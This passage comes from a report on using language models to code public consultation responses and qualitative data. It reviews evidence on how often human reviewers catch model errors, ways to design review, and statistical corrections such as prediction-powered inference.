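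The calculation doesn't ensure that the sample includes rare themes either. A theme raised by 1% of people, or 50 out of 5,000, has a 30% chance of not appearing in the sample. CAT's golden insights are meant to catch such themes, but they depend on the model finding them, and the reviewer is unlikely to notice if the model misses one.

The blind and live results together give a rough estimate of how many of CAT's missed themes reviewers found. Suppose a consultation has 100 themes and CAT finds 75 of them, as in the blind test. If those 75 make up 90% of the list after review, as in the live pilots, the final list has about 83 themes, so reviewers found about eight of the 25 that CAT missed. With the figures for the transport strategy alone, they found about 14 of the 25. These estimates could be too low, because CAT may have found more than 75% of the themes in the live pilots, especially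 after the model upgrades. Still, recall in a live pilot can be high even when many themes are missing, because the calculation leaves out any theme that both CAT and the reviewers overlooked.

Reviewers put effort into this step, taking an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, or about a minute and a half each, and often discussing changes with colleagues. The pilots provide good evidence that reviewers improve the list, but the claim about nearly 100% would need a separate check of how often they recognise a theme that CAT has left out.

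### Accuracy for different groups of people

The department tested whether CAT assigned themes less accurately for some groups of respondents. It used 3,612 responses to three of the blind questions, all from people who had given their age, sex, ethnicity, education, disability status and main language. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in F1. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher for Asian respondents and those from mixed ethnic backgrounds than for white respondents. For people whose main language was not English, it was one point lower, with a standard error of two points, so the data are compatible with a drop of about five points or no drop.

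This is good evidence against large differences among the groups tested, partly because the people who coded the responses had not seen CAT's answers. But all the respondents came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and probably wrote better English than some members of the public who answer consultations. Only 11 were aged 70 or over, and seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The department also did not test whether CAT overlooks themes that matter mainly to one group.

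Model B's errors on refugees and hosts showed that results can be biased even when accuracy is equal. The department would therefore also need to compare missed and added labels for each theme and group.

The benefits evaluation compared respondents with and without a disability. Consult's F1 was 0.82 for both groups, and reviewers changed its answers for 27.0% of responses from people with a disability and 27.6% of responses from people without one. Because these reviewers had seen Consult's answers, the comparison covers only the errors they noticed. If they were worse at spotting errors in responses from disabled people, the two groups could look equal even if Consult had made more errors on those responses.

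### Rankings, percentages and summaries

The departments have a reasonable case for accepting some errors. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share of respondents who raise a theme does not measure public opinion. Officials mostly want to know which concerns are common and what arguments people make. Human coders are also inconsistent, and for large consultations they may read only a sample, while the tools process every response. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

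Theme rankings were fairly stable. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' changes moved the average theme by half a place, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. The comparison left out themes present in fewer than 5% of responses. In Scotland, most themes also moved very little, though in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

One of the Scottish questions shows that a small shift can matter. Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. After review, A had 250 and B had 329, so a minister who asked which theme was most common would have received a different answer. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three themes as unchanged, which is true except for their order.

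The best evidence on rankings comes from CAT's blind test, because the reviewers could not see CAT's coding and so it could not influence their order. The rank correlation between CAT's ordering of themes and people's averaged 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to 0.51 on one question, but many of the themes there were almost equally common, so small differences in the counts changed their order.

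Percentages need more caution than rankings. The Department for Transport gives users a confidence interval for how common each theme is, calculated by repeatedly resampling the coded responses. The interval reflects the uncertainty from having one set of respondents instead of another, but it doesn't account for CAT's mistakes, which remain in the resampled data. Suppose CAT assigns a theme to 20% of 25,600 responses, the average number per question in the department's consultation on driving tests. The interval would extend about half a percentage point either side of 20%. If one in five of those assignments were wrong and CAT had missed no responses that expressed the theme, the true figure would be 16%, far outside the interval.

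The department had hoped to use the models' internal probabilities to flag doubtful assignments. But the probabilities appeared to be close to 100% for every assignment the team tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong. A tool that misapplies a theme can repeat the same mistake across thousands of responses, whereas inconsistent human coders tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the totals.

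Canada's government reported a 90% success rate for the AI analysis of its 2025 consultation on AI. This could be the share of themes assigned correctly, of output that people accepted, or of responses that the system processed without a fault. Only the first would measure coding accuracy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the government's summary of the consultation. Even perfect coding would not refute such criticism, because officials can code every response correctly and still write a summary that leaves out an important disagreement.

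## Whether reviewers catch known errors

The evaluations of Consult and CAT counted the changes officials made, but nobody had a list of the tools' errors to compare those changes with. To test review directly, researchers give reviewers a set of model-written codes or themes that includes known errors, and let them work at their usual pace with their usual materials. The researchers then count the errors that reviewers catch, the errors they miss, and the correct labels they wrongly change or reject. Without that last count, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

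A limited search, which did not cover medical databases such as PubMed, found no study that tested whether reviewers catch known errors in AI-assisted qualitative coding. The experiments in which coders moved towards a model's suggestions can't show this, because nobody knew which suggestions were wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking other kinds of text or data, and the results vary widely. Physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty messages in one study, while office staff in another avoided almost nine in ten wrong answers.

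### What coding research already has

Dunivin and colleagues audited GPT-4o's labels for the Apache emails and identified 100 that were wrong. They could test whether reviewers catch these errors by giving the audited labels to researchers who have not seen the results and counting how many of the 100 each person catches.

Other studies have people check a model's labels without first counting the errors in them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people corrected a model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 short texts. They agreed with the model, and with each other, on 70% to 80% of labels. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. But the researchers gave them no definitions and asked for intuitive judgements, so there were no correct labels to compare their corrections with.

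*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports an error rate after human review but not before it, so the review could have removed most of the original errors or almost none. People had labelled machine-learning papers by the kinds of annotation they contained, and the labels had passed a human quality check. When the researchers re-examined 100 of them with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong.

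A full test can use a model's real mistakes or errors planted in output that experts have already approved. Real mistakes are more representative, but someone has to establish that they are mistakes. The judges at RAND blamed the human label in most of the disagreements they examined, and Matveyenko and colleagues attribute some of the model's errors to excerpts that lacked the context of the full document.

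Researchers can remove much of this doubt by planting errors. They could reverse a negation, attribute a quotation to the wrong participant, replace "self-hatred" with the broader "negative emotions", or delete a theme. They would need to count each type of error separately, because a reviewer who finds every misattributed quotation may still miss a deleted theme.

### Physicians and drafted messages

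Biro and colleagues published a simulation in 2025 in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, an independent summary of the study, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four.

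A second summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), describes the errors as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. It reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If both ranges reflect differences between the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in, so they would have appeared as active reviewers in a log of edits.

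In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Reviewers' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether they are catching its mistakes. The test included only four faulty drafts, so the result depends heavily on how subtle those errors were. Neither summary gives a figure for correct drafts that physicians made worse.

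Checking a drafted reply to a patient is in some ways easier than reviewing themes. The reply is short, the reviewer is an expert, and whether a statement about a medicine is false does not depend on who reads it. But the patient's message does not usually contain the right answer, so the physician needs medical knowledge to spot an error, whereas a reviewer checking a code can look up what the participant said.

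### Office staff who avoided most wrong answers

Reviewers did much better in a study at a large multinational company. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees to write replies to colleagues' questions about topics such as leave, health insurance and travel. Each participant completed eight tasks, and for each one saw a company document (555 words on average) and a draft reply from a language model.

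Four of the drafts were accurate, and the other four sounded relevant but had no support in the document. One assured an employee that they could use the corporate credit card for a hotel on a personal trip, although the policy called for a personal card.

Participants used at least part of the draft in 92% of the tasks where it was accurate and in 13% of those where it was wrong (about 18 of 136 replies, from 12 of the 34 participants). They could evidently tell accurate drafts from wrong ones. Some may have ignored a wrong draft because they preferred to write their own reply, but that can't explain why they used nearly all the accurate ones.

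Several conditions probably helped participants catch errors. The document was short and always in view, and the instructions told participants to check the draft against it because the AI might be wrong. Half the drafts were wrong, so anyone who checked soon had a reason to keep checking. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, an old model, and from a version of it adapted to this kind of conversation. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and those it did make might be harder to spot.

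Participants who rejected a wrong draft did not always write a good reply. The researchers scored each reply on six yes-or-no criteria for faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Replies averaged 5.77 when the draft was accurate and 4.34 when it was wrong. Some participants copied the wrong answer and added the right one after it, so the employee with the hotel booking would have read that both cards were acceptable.

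A reviewer of codes can do the same by adding the right code without removing the wrong one. This improves recall, but the wrong code still lowers precision. Scottish officials added themes more than twice as often as they removed them, which could partly reflect this habit, although Consult may simply have missed more themes than it wrongly assigned.

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested three ways of making people think before they accepted a draft. One group had to write their own reply first, another had to read the document first, and a third saw the document with the sentences most similar to the draft highlighted. None of the three methods significantly reduced the harm from wrong drafts. With about 11 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also complained that the highlighting usually marked the wrong part of the document, so the result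 is weak evidence about how well accurate highlighting would work.

### Summaries with links to the source

More precise highlighting made a large difference in the *Traceable Text* experiment (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024). Participants saw doctors' notes beside summaries written by GPT-4. A typical note had 300 words and a typical summary 150. The analysis covers 20 people with a median age of 60, most of them recruited from a university-affiliated council of patients and families.

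Each person answered four questions where the summary contained an error GPT-4 had actually made, and four where physicians had verified the summary. For half the questions, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with an error | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 75% | 90% |
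| Average time, summary with an error | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40. They only approximate detection rates, because readers had to tick every correct option out of five and could miss one even if they noticed the error. The researchers had also designed these questions to be tricky. But without links, the same readers correctly answered 75% of the questions about verified summaries, so the errors in the summaries probably caused many of the failures.

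The note was short and beside the summary in both conditions, so having the source at hand was not enough. Readers also had to find the relevant passage and notice that it contradicted a fluent sentence in the summary. The links located the passage for them and could highlight it together with the sentence it contradicted. A phrase without a link might have no basis in the note.

Readers' confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions, although their accuracy did. Readers without links had little idea how often they were wrong, so asking reviewers whether they were sure of their corrections would not have exposed the problem.

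GPT-4 had also generated the links, which were useful but not always correct. Medical experts checked 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning from the note, and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look better supported than it is, and that easy links might discourage people from reading the whole source.

### Rejecting everything as a benchmark

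In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught most of the copying errors in a table, which are easy to verify, but missed most of the errors that broke the task's rules. The researchers modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with the same kind of table, and experts had established the right answers in advance. Of the studies here, this comes closest to a planted-error test of labelling.

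Beck and colleagues also counted correct figures that people rejected, which makes the results look much weaker. Overall, participants handled 66% to 68% of the seven scored suggestions correctly. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%.

Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small to matter. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy. If so, a coding team would gain more from explaining the codebook than from urging reviewers to concentrate.

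### Data for systematic reviews

Researchers who write a systematic review extract the same items from every study they include, such as the number of participants and the outcomes. This resembles deductive coding because they fix the list of items in advance and can trace each entry to a passage. They also work through whole articles, so the task is closer to coding interviews than checking a 300-word note is.

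*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of extracting data for six reviews that were already under way. In one, three versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified the results. The other, run in parallel, used only people. Assessors then compared the entries from both with a reference standard, without knowing which process had produced each entry.

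| | Claude with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The comparison covers 9,341 items from 63 studies, and using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This is a good result for human review, especially because the reviewers were working on real reviews they meant to finish. The versions of Claude used are now old, and newer ones would probably leave the verifier less to correct.

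Calculating the share of Claude's errors that the verifiers caught requires its original error rate as well as the rate after verification. Assuming the verifiers introduced no new errors, they caught a quarter of Claude's errors if it originally got 12% of the items wrong, and 70% if it got 30% wrong.

The remaining errors were mostly omissions. For every 100 items that belonged in the tables, the process with Claude left out about 11 and added fewer than one wrong entry. The people who worked without a model left out slightly more, so the model did not create this weakness. A reviewer of extracted data can see that an expected field, such as the one for dropouts, is empty, but a reviewer of qualitative coding has no list of expected themes to check against.

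A second model is not necessarily a better checker than a human reviewer. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a language model to review the data.

| Planted error | Caught by the model |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of objective | 0 of 7 |
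| Entries swapped between columns or rows | 0 of 40 |
| Random text inserted | 1 of 4 |

The model approved the rest, sometimes citing a page number for an entry that was not there. GPT-4o did far better on the Apache emails, catching 76% of the wrong labels in its second pass. The prompt in that study described the kinds of mistake to look for, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks were also very different.

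### How these tasks compare with reviewing themes

| Task | Is there a right answer? | Is the source at hand? | How long is it? | What does a miss cost the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission figures | Yes | Yes | One table | At most a small bonus |
| Replies to patients | Usually | Only partly, since the answer may depend on medical knowledge | A short message | Nothing in the simulation, but possible harm to a patient in practice |
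| Replies to employees | Yes | Yes | About 555 words | Nothing in the experiment |
| Summaries of medical notes | Yes | Yes | About 300 words | Nothing in the experiment |
| Data for systematic reviews | Usually | Yes | A whole article | An error in the team's own review |
| A list of themes | Often several defensible ones | Only if the reviewer opens the transcripts | Often 17,000 words or more | Usually nothing, as few readers ever see the transcripts |

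The medical experts in the summary study took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct a typical summary and its links against its 300-word note. At that pace, 17,000 words of transcripts would take between nine and 24 hours, so a reviewer with one afternoon could check only part of them that closely. A reviewer of themes doesn't need to check every phrase, so the real figure could be much lower.

Errors were also common in these experiments, affecting 22% of the physicians' drafts and half of the drafts for employees, so the results may overstate how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare.

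For verifiable mistakes, such as a false quotation or a reversed negation, the evidence supports a rough range. People caught about 80% of copying errors in tables and avoided 87% of the unsupported replies to employees, while physicians caught only a third of the faulty drafts. These results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be averaged into a figure for coding, but they do mean that a research team can't safely assume its reviewers catch nearly everything. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 31% of errors that broke a written rule, but they were crowdworkers who had only just learned the rules. Researchers who wrote their own codebook should do better.

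This evidence doesn't allow an estimate of how often reviewers catch overgeneralisation. Some of GPT-4's errors in the medical summaries were extrapolations, claims that the note did not state but that were not necessarily false. The published results combine these with outright contradictions. An overgeneralised theme may also be harder to catch than an extrapolation, because its source passages do support it. If a reviewer followed a link from the theme "negative emotions" to a woman describing how she hated herself, the passage would fit the theme and might reassure them.

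There is also no detection rate for missing themes. The physicians overlooked some harmful omissions, but the summaries of that study don't separate these from factual errors. In the data extraction study, verifiers failed to catch some omissions even with a list of items to look for. The CAT study is closer to qualitative coding, and the earlier estimate was that officials found between eight and 14 of every 25 themes CAT had missed. That estimate assumes CAT missed as many themes in live consultations as in the blind test.

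The interface for medical summaries has a feature that might help reviewers find omissions. Readers could hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covered, leaving the omitted passages unhighlighted. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure whether readers found omissions this way. With themes, the feature would reveal an omission only if the model had left the relevant passages uncoded. Claude had filed the robot users' remarks about control under three other themes, so they would all have been highlighted. A realistic test would plant omissions of this kind by deleting an approved theme and distributing its passages among the remaining themes.

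## Ways of organising review and measuring how well it works

A research team can have reviewers judge passages before they see the model's answer, or help them find errors faster after they see it. Researchers have rarely tested whether either approach raises the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the evidence for most review designs comes from related experiments. A team can still measure how well its own reviewers do, and it can correct its final percentages without finding every error.

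### Coding before seeing the model's answer

To avoid anchoring, a person can code a random sample of passages before seeing the model's codes. This shows what a reader finds unaided, including remarks the model skipped. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends hand-coding a small random sample before a model codes the rest, mainly to find out where the codebook is unclear. In the fistula study, applying the codebook took about 3.5 hours per transcript, so coding three of its 17 interviews blind would have taken about ten hours. A warning takes less time, but the one in the school-plans experiment barely reduced agreement with the model.

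In *Exploring Student and Faculty Insights on Ultrasound Education for Final-Year Medical Students* (Bashir, Al-Rajhi and colleagues, 2026), one researcher coded all 25 transcripts by hand, while two others had GPT-4o suggest codes and checked each suggestion against the transcript. All three drafted their own themes before agreeing on a final set, so the hand coder could supply themes that GPT-4o missed. But coding everything by hand saves no time, and the study did not test whether it improved the final themes. The reviewers also discarded suggestions that duplicated the hand coder's codes, which makes it harder to tell how often GPT-4o and the hand coder agreed.

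He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether experts contribute more by judging cases or by editing a model's work. Their project had 30 labels for tutoring strategies. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances using an early codebook, and the researchers picked out utterances on which the models disagreed. Two experts then helped GPT-5.6 Sol revise the codebook in three ways. The researchers scored each revision by having the six models apply it to 4,032 utterances that the experts had already coded.

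| Codebook | What the experts did | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Wrote it quickly at the start | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Nothing | 53.1% |
| Revised with edits | Accepted, rejected or edited proposed wording | 53.7% at best |
| Revised with answers | Answered questions about unclear rules | 60.5% at best |
| Revised with labelled cases | Labelled 120 disputed utterances and gave reasons | 64.9% |
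| Experts' own final version | Revised it over six months | 57.8% |

Having the experts edit the model's proposals was barely better than leaving them out. Having them label cases worked best and took about three hours per expert, but each expert had already spent an estimated 300 hours on the project, so newcomers might do less well. GPT-5.6 Sol could also change 24 entries after the labelling, whereas the experts checked only 12 when editing. The results come from one project and measure codebook quality, so they do not show how many wrong labels a reviewer would catch.

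In independent double coding, two people code the same passages separately, measure their agreement and discuss the differences. This can catch individual slips and expose vague rules, but it takes twice the coding time, plus meetings. Both people have to code without seeing the model's suggestions, because seeing the same suggestions in itself raises agreement.

Clearer coding rules can greatly increase agreement between coders. In one task in Nakamura and colleagues' study, three doctoral students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.27. (Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works for more than two coders.) After the researchers clarified the codebook, the same students recoded the same texts and reached 0.64. They were the study's authors and had seen the texts before, which probably helped. However, several models' agreement with them also rose, to between 0.54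 and 0.64.

Codes that human coders agree on can still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), experts judged codes from three people and five models without knowing which were which. They preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time and the models' codes 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human coders' consensus also sometimes differed from the experts' judgement.

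### Links, quotations and contrary cases

Links can take reviewers from a theme in the model's output to the passages behind it. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every quotation, code and theme has its own identifier. A log records each merge, split or deletion with a reason, so a reviewer can see which distinctions disappeared. Yi and colleagues evaluated the quality of the resulting codebooks but did not test whether reviewers caught more errors. The best evidence that links help is still the experiment with doctors' notes.

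Following links takes reviewers little time, but the links start from the codes the model kept. The system drops infrequent codes that do not fit under a broader one, so a worry that only two patients mentioned could be lost.

Quotation matching is an easy way to check for invented wording. The method in *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) first searches the transcript for the exact words, then for a passage with a similarity score of at least 0.80, and leaves unclear cases to a person. The exact search is safer because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "I was worried about the cost" and "I wasn't worried about the cost", may score above 0.80. A reviewer should therefore see near matches too.

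Such a search can flag many excerpts. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), 68 (27%) of the excerpts from one version of GPT-4o were summaries instead of direct quotations.

A match doesn't show that the model chose the right passage. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and colleagues, 2026) compared the excerpts that a model and people selected from a charity's evaluation reports. The model's precision was 0.41 and its recall 0.53, so it missed almost half of the excerpts people had chosen. Some of its extra excerpts may have been reasonable, because the human coders usually coded a repeated point only once. Checking the model's work also took some of the time it saved. Martinez Montes and colleagues try to avoid such problems by giving the model feedback as it codes each segment, instead of checking everything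 at the end, but their blind evaluation can't show whether this catches more errors.

A reviewer can test for overgeneralisation by searching for people who contradict a theme. The main finding of the ultrasound study was that students learned to produce images but not to use them in clinical decisions. However, three of the 21 students said they were moderately confident about using images this way. Bashir and colleagues found that these students credited mentors or their own initiative for their confidence, and concluded that the exceptions supported the theme.

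That is a reasonable reading, but a team can explain almost any exception afterwards. The search would be more convincing if the team decided beforehand what would count against the theme, such as several students crediting the course. The search also requires someone to read well beyond the quotations the model selected. Bashir and colleagues used this method but did not test how many overgeneralised themes it catches.

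### Alternatives, confidence and disagreement between models

A screen can also show competing codes instead of one. For the nurse who stopped speaking up in meetings, it might offer "exhaustion" and "protest" and ask the reviewer to choose. This should reduce the influence of any one code, but reviewers may still overlook a third reading, and comparing codes takes longer. The New York experiment varied how suggestions looked, but every version showed only the labels GPT-4 had chosen, so it did not test this.

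Showing reviewers the model's confidence could direct them to doubtful labels, provided that the scores are lower when the model is wrong. CAT's confidence scores were close to 100% even for assignments that reviewers rejected. *Agreement Is Not Quality* finds that using confidence to decide what people should check benefited 16 codes in a 72-item codebook for messages from schoolteachers and other educators. Another 15 codes needed human expertise, and models did better than people on 12. A team would need its own human-coded data to find out which codes belong in which group.

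Disagreement between models is another way to choose passages for review. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and the three doctoral students 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured the models' disagreement on each text as

2*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of models that applied the label. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, it averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. A score of 0.250 is roughly what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce.

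Disagreement between models helps to find ambiguous passages and unclear rules. This method requires several model runs, plus whatever expert time the team spends on the passages it finds. But models can all give the same wrong answer, and then nobody reviews the passage.

It is unclear how often models make the same mistakes in qualitative coding, but they often do in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. Models from different companies can also get the same questions wrong. In a small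 test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong.

Suppose several models code 1,000 passages and disagree on 200. The majority label is wrong on 60 of those 200, and on 40 of the 800 where the models agree. A perfect reviewer who checked only the disputed passages would leave 40 errors. If the reviewer also checked a random 80 of the 800, they would expect to find about four errors, which would suggest about 40 among the 800. Having the same model recheck its work, as with the Apache emails, cannot replace this sample, because the model can repeat its first misreading.

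### Planted errors and random checks

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the model's coding. If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. Catching 96 of 160 would give the same rate but narrow the interval to about 52% to 67%. Either result describes only the reviewer tested, so a team with several reviewers should test each of them.

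The overall rate can hide large differences between types of error. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are quotations attributed to the wrong participant and 20 are reversed negations, and the reviewer catches 18 of the misattributed quotations but only six of the negations. Even with such small numbers, the intervals of about 70% to 97% and 15% to 52% would not overlap, so the team would know to check negations again.

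The detection rate also helps estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer corrects 30 real errors, and catches real and planted errors equally often, the output originally had about 30 / 0.60 = 50 real errors, so about 20 remain. Given the interval for the detection rate, the number remaining could be anywhere from 11 to 37. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, these estimates would be too low. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones.

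A random check measures the remaining errors more directly. After review, the team draws labels at random and has someone judge each passage against the code's definition without seeing what the model or the reviewer decided. If this check finds no errors in 100 labels, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which is 600 errors in a project with 20,000 labels. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). To rule out a rate above 1%, the team would need to check about 300 labels and find no errors.

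Checking a random sample of the model's labels doesn't find missing themes, and neither does having a checker code the data with the existing codebook. If the model never created a theme about the cost of equipment, there is no "cost" label to sample or for the checker to apply. Planting wrong labels tests whether reviewers notice incorrect labels, which is a different skill from noticing missing themes. A team could delete a known theme to see whether reviewers notice, but finding that theme doesn't reveal any others the model has missed.

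Someone has to read passages without the model's list to look for missing themes. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) recommends having trained coders apply a finished codebook to new data, and notes that few studies do this. If those coders could mark passages that no code fits, as Scottish officials did with "Other", they could also find gaps in the list.

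### Correcting a percentage with blind human codes

When a team only needs to know how common a theme is, it can correct the total without correcting each label. Suppose a model marks "cost" in 30% of 10,000 consultation responses. The correction has four steps:

1. Draw 400 responses at random.
2. Have people code them for cost without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each of the 400, subtract the model's label from the person's, counting "cost" as 1 and "not cost" as 0. A surplus label gives −1, a missed one gives +1, and agreement gives 0.
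4. Average these differences and add the result to the model's percentage for all 10,000 responses.

Suppose the sample looks like this.

| | Model marks cost | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person marks cost | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Person does not | 42 | 258 | 300 |
| Total | 132 | 268 | 400 |

The average difference is (10 − 42) / 400, or −8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes as the average of the model's predictions plus the average difference between the human and model labels.

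The human codes alone would have given an estimate of 25%. The corrected figure is lower because the model coded 33% of the sample as mentioning cost but only 30% of all responses, which suggests that the sample contained too many responses about cost by chance. The 95% interval is about 18.6% to 25.4% for the corrected figure, compared with 20.8% to 29.2% for the human codes alone. Without the model, people would have had to code about 600 responses to get an equally precise estimate.

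Design-based supervised learning extends this idea. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, train a second program to predict the human code from the language model's label and other information about the document. Each document then receives a corrected value,

*g* + (*R* / *π*)(*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is the prediction, *Y* is the human code, *R* is 1 if a person coded the document and 0 if not, and *π* is the chance that the document had of entering the human sample.

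In the cost example, *π* is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. If *g* is the model's label, a surplus label in the sample becomes 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a missed label becomes 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25. These values make no sense for a single response because each sampled error stands for about 25 in the whole set. The total is 3,000 + 25 × (10 − 42) = 2,200, again 22% of 10,000.

Researchers can also use the corrected values to compare groups. For model B, which reversed the difference between refugees and hosts, human codes from random samples of both groups would on average restore the true difference. Such problems can occur even when accuracy is high. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

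Researchers can sample documents for review at different rates, as long as they know each document's chance of selection. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a model had checked 4,879 documents for information such as names and race. The researchers gave short documents a 3.84% chance of human review and long ones a 0.715% chance, which produced a sample of 103. Each sampled short document counts for about 26 documents, and each long one for about 140.

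The same weighting lets a team concentrate on doubtful passages. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that send people the cases where their labels should help most, then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. Every passage still needs some chance of selection, because if people code only the passages on which models disagree, they will miss errors the models share.

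The team also has to keep the 400 responses out of the model's instructions. If the team uses them as worked examples or to improve the prompt, the model will probably do better on them than on the other 9,600, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call a similar mistake double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

### When correction gains little

Adding a model's labels does not always make the estimate more precise. Suppose only 2% of responses mention cost and the model is right on 97% of all responses. Its errors then outnumber the responses that mention cost, and the simple correction gives a wider interval than the human codes alone. More refined versions of the correction avoid this by giving less weight to a poor model's labels.

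Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 21 ways of reducing errors on 37 annotation tasks. Researchers using only 100 human labels would have reported a nonexistent effect about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without correction raised this to 30–40%. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false findings down to the expected level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A team with a small human sample may therefore be unable to tell whether two groups differ.

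Teams can find it hard to know in advance whether correcting model labels is worth the effort. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found no formula for deciding when to correct them and when simply to collect more expert codes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) has since derived sample-size formulas for one family of methods, but a team would still need a pilot sample to estimate how closely its model's labels follow the human codes.

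### The assumption that the human codes are right

All these calculations treat the human codes as correct. If the people who coded the 400 responses overlooked one in five mentions of cost and made no other mistakes, the corrected figure of 22% would be too low, and the best estimate would be 22% / 0.8 = 27.5%. Coding more responses in the same way would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

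Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a partial remedy. Two people code the sample, and an expert decides the right code for some of the passages. The expert can review more of the passages they disagree on, but must also review some they agree on, because both may have made the same mistake. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the human codes, then uses the corrected codes to adjust the model's total. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than when using the expert's decisions alone, as long as the other human codes contained useful information. The method still assumes that the expert is right.

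Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when passages have several defensible codes. If 20% of responses clearly mention cost and another 6% could be read either way, the share lies between 20% and 26%. This is correct only if the clear responses have the right label. The range doesn't include sampling uncertainty, so the team has to report that too. If many passages are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, but it is still better than a precise figure that depends on who did the coding.

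### What authors should disclose

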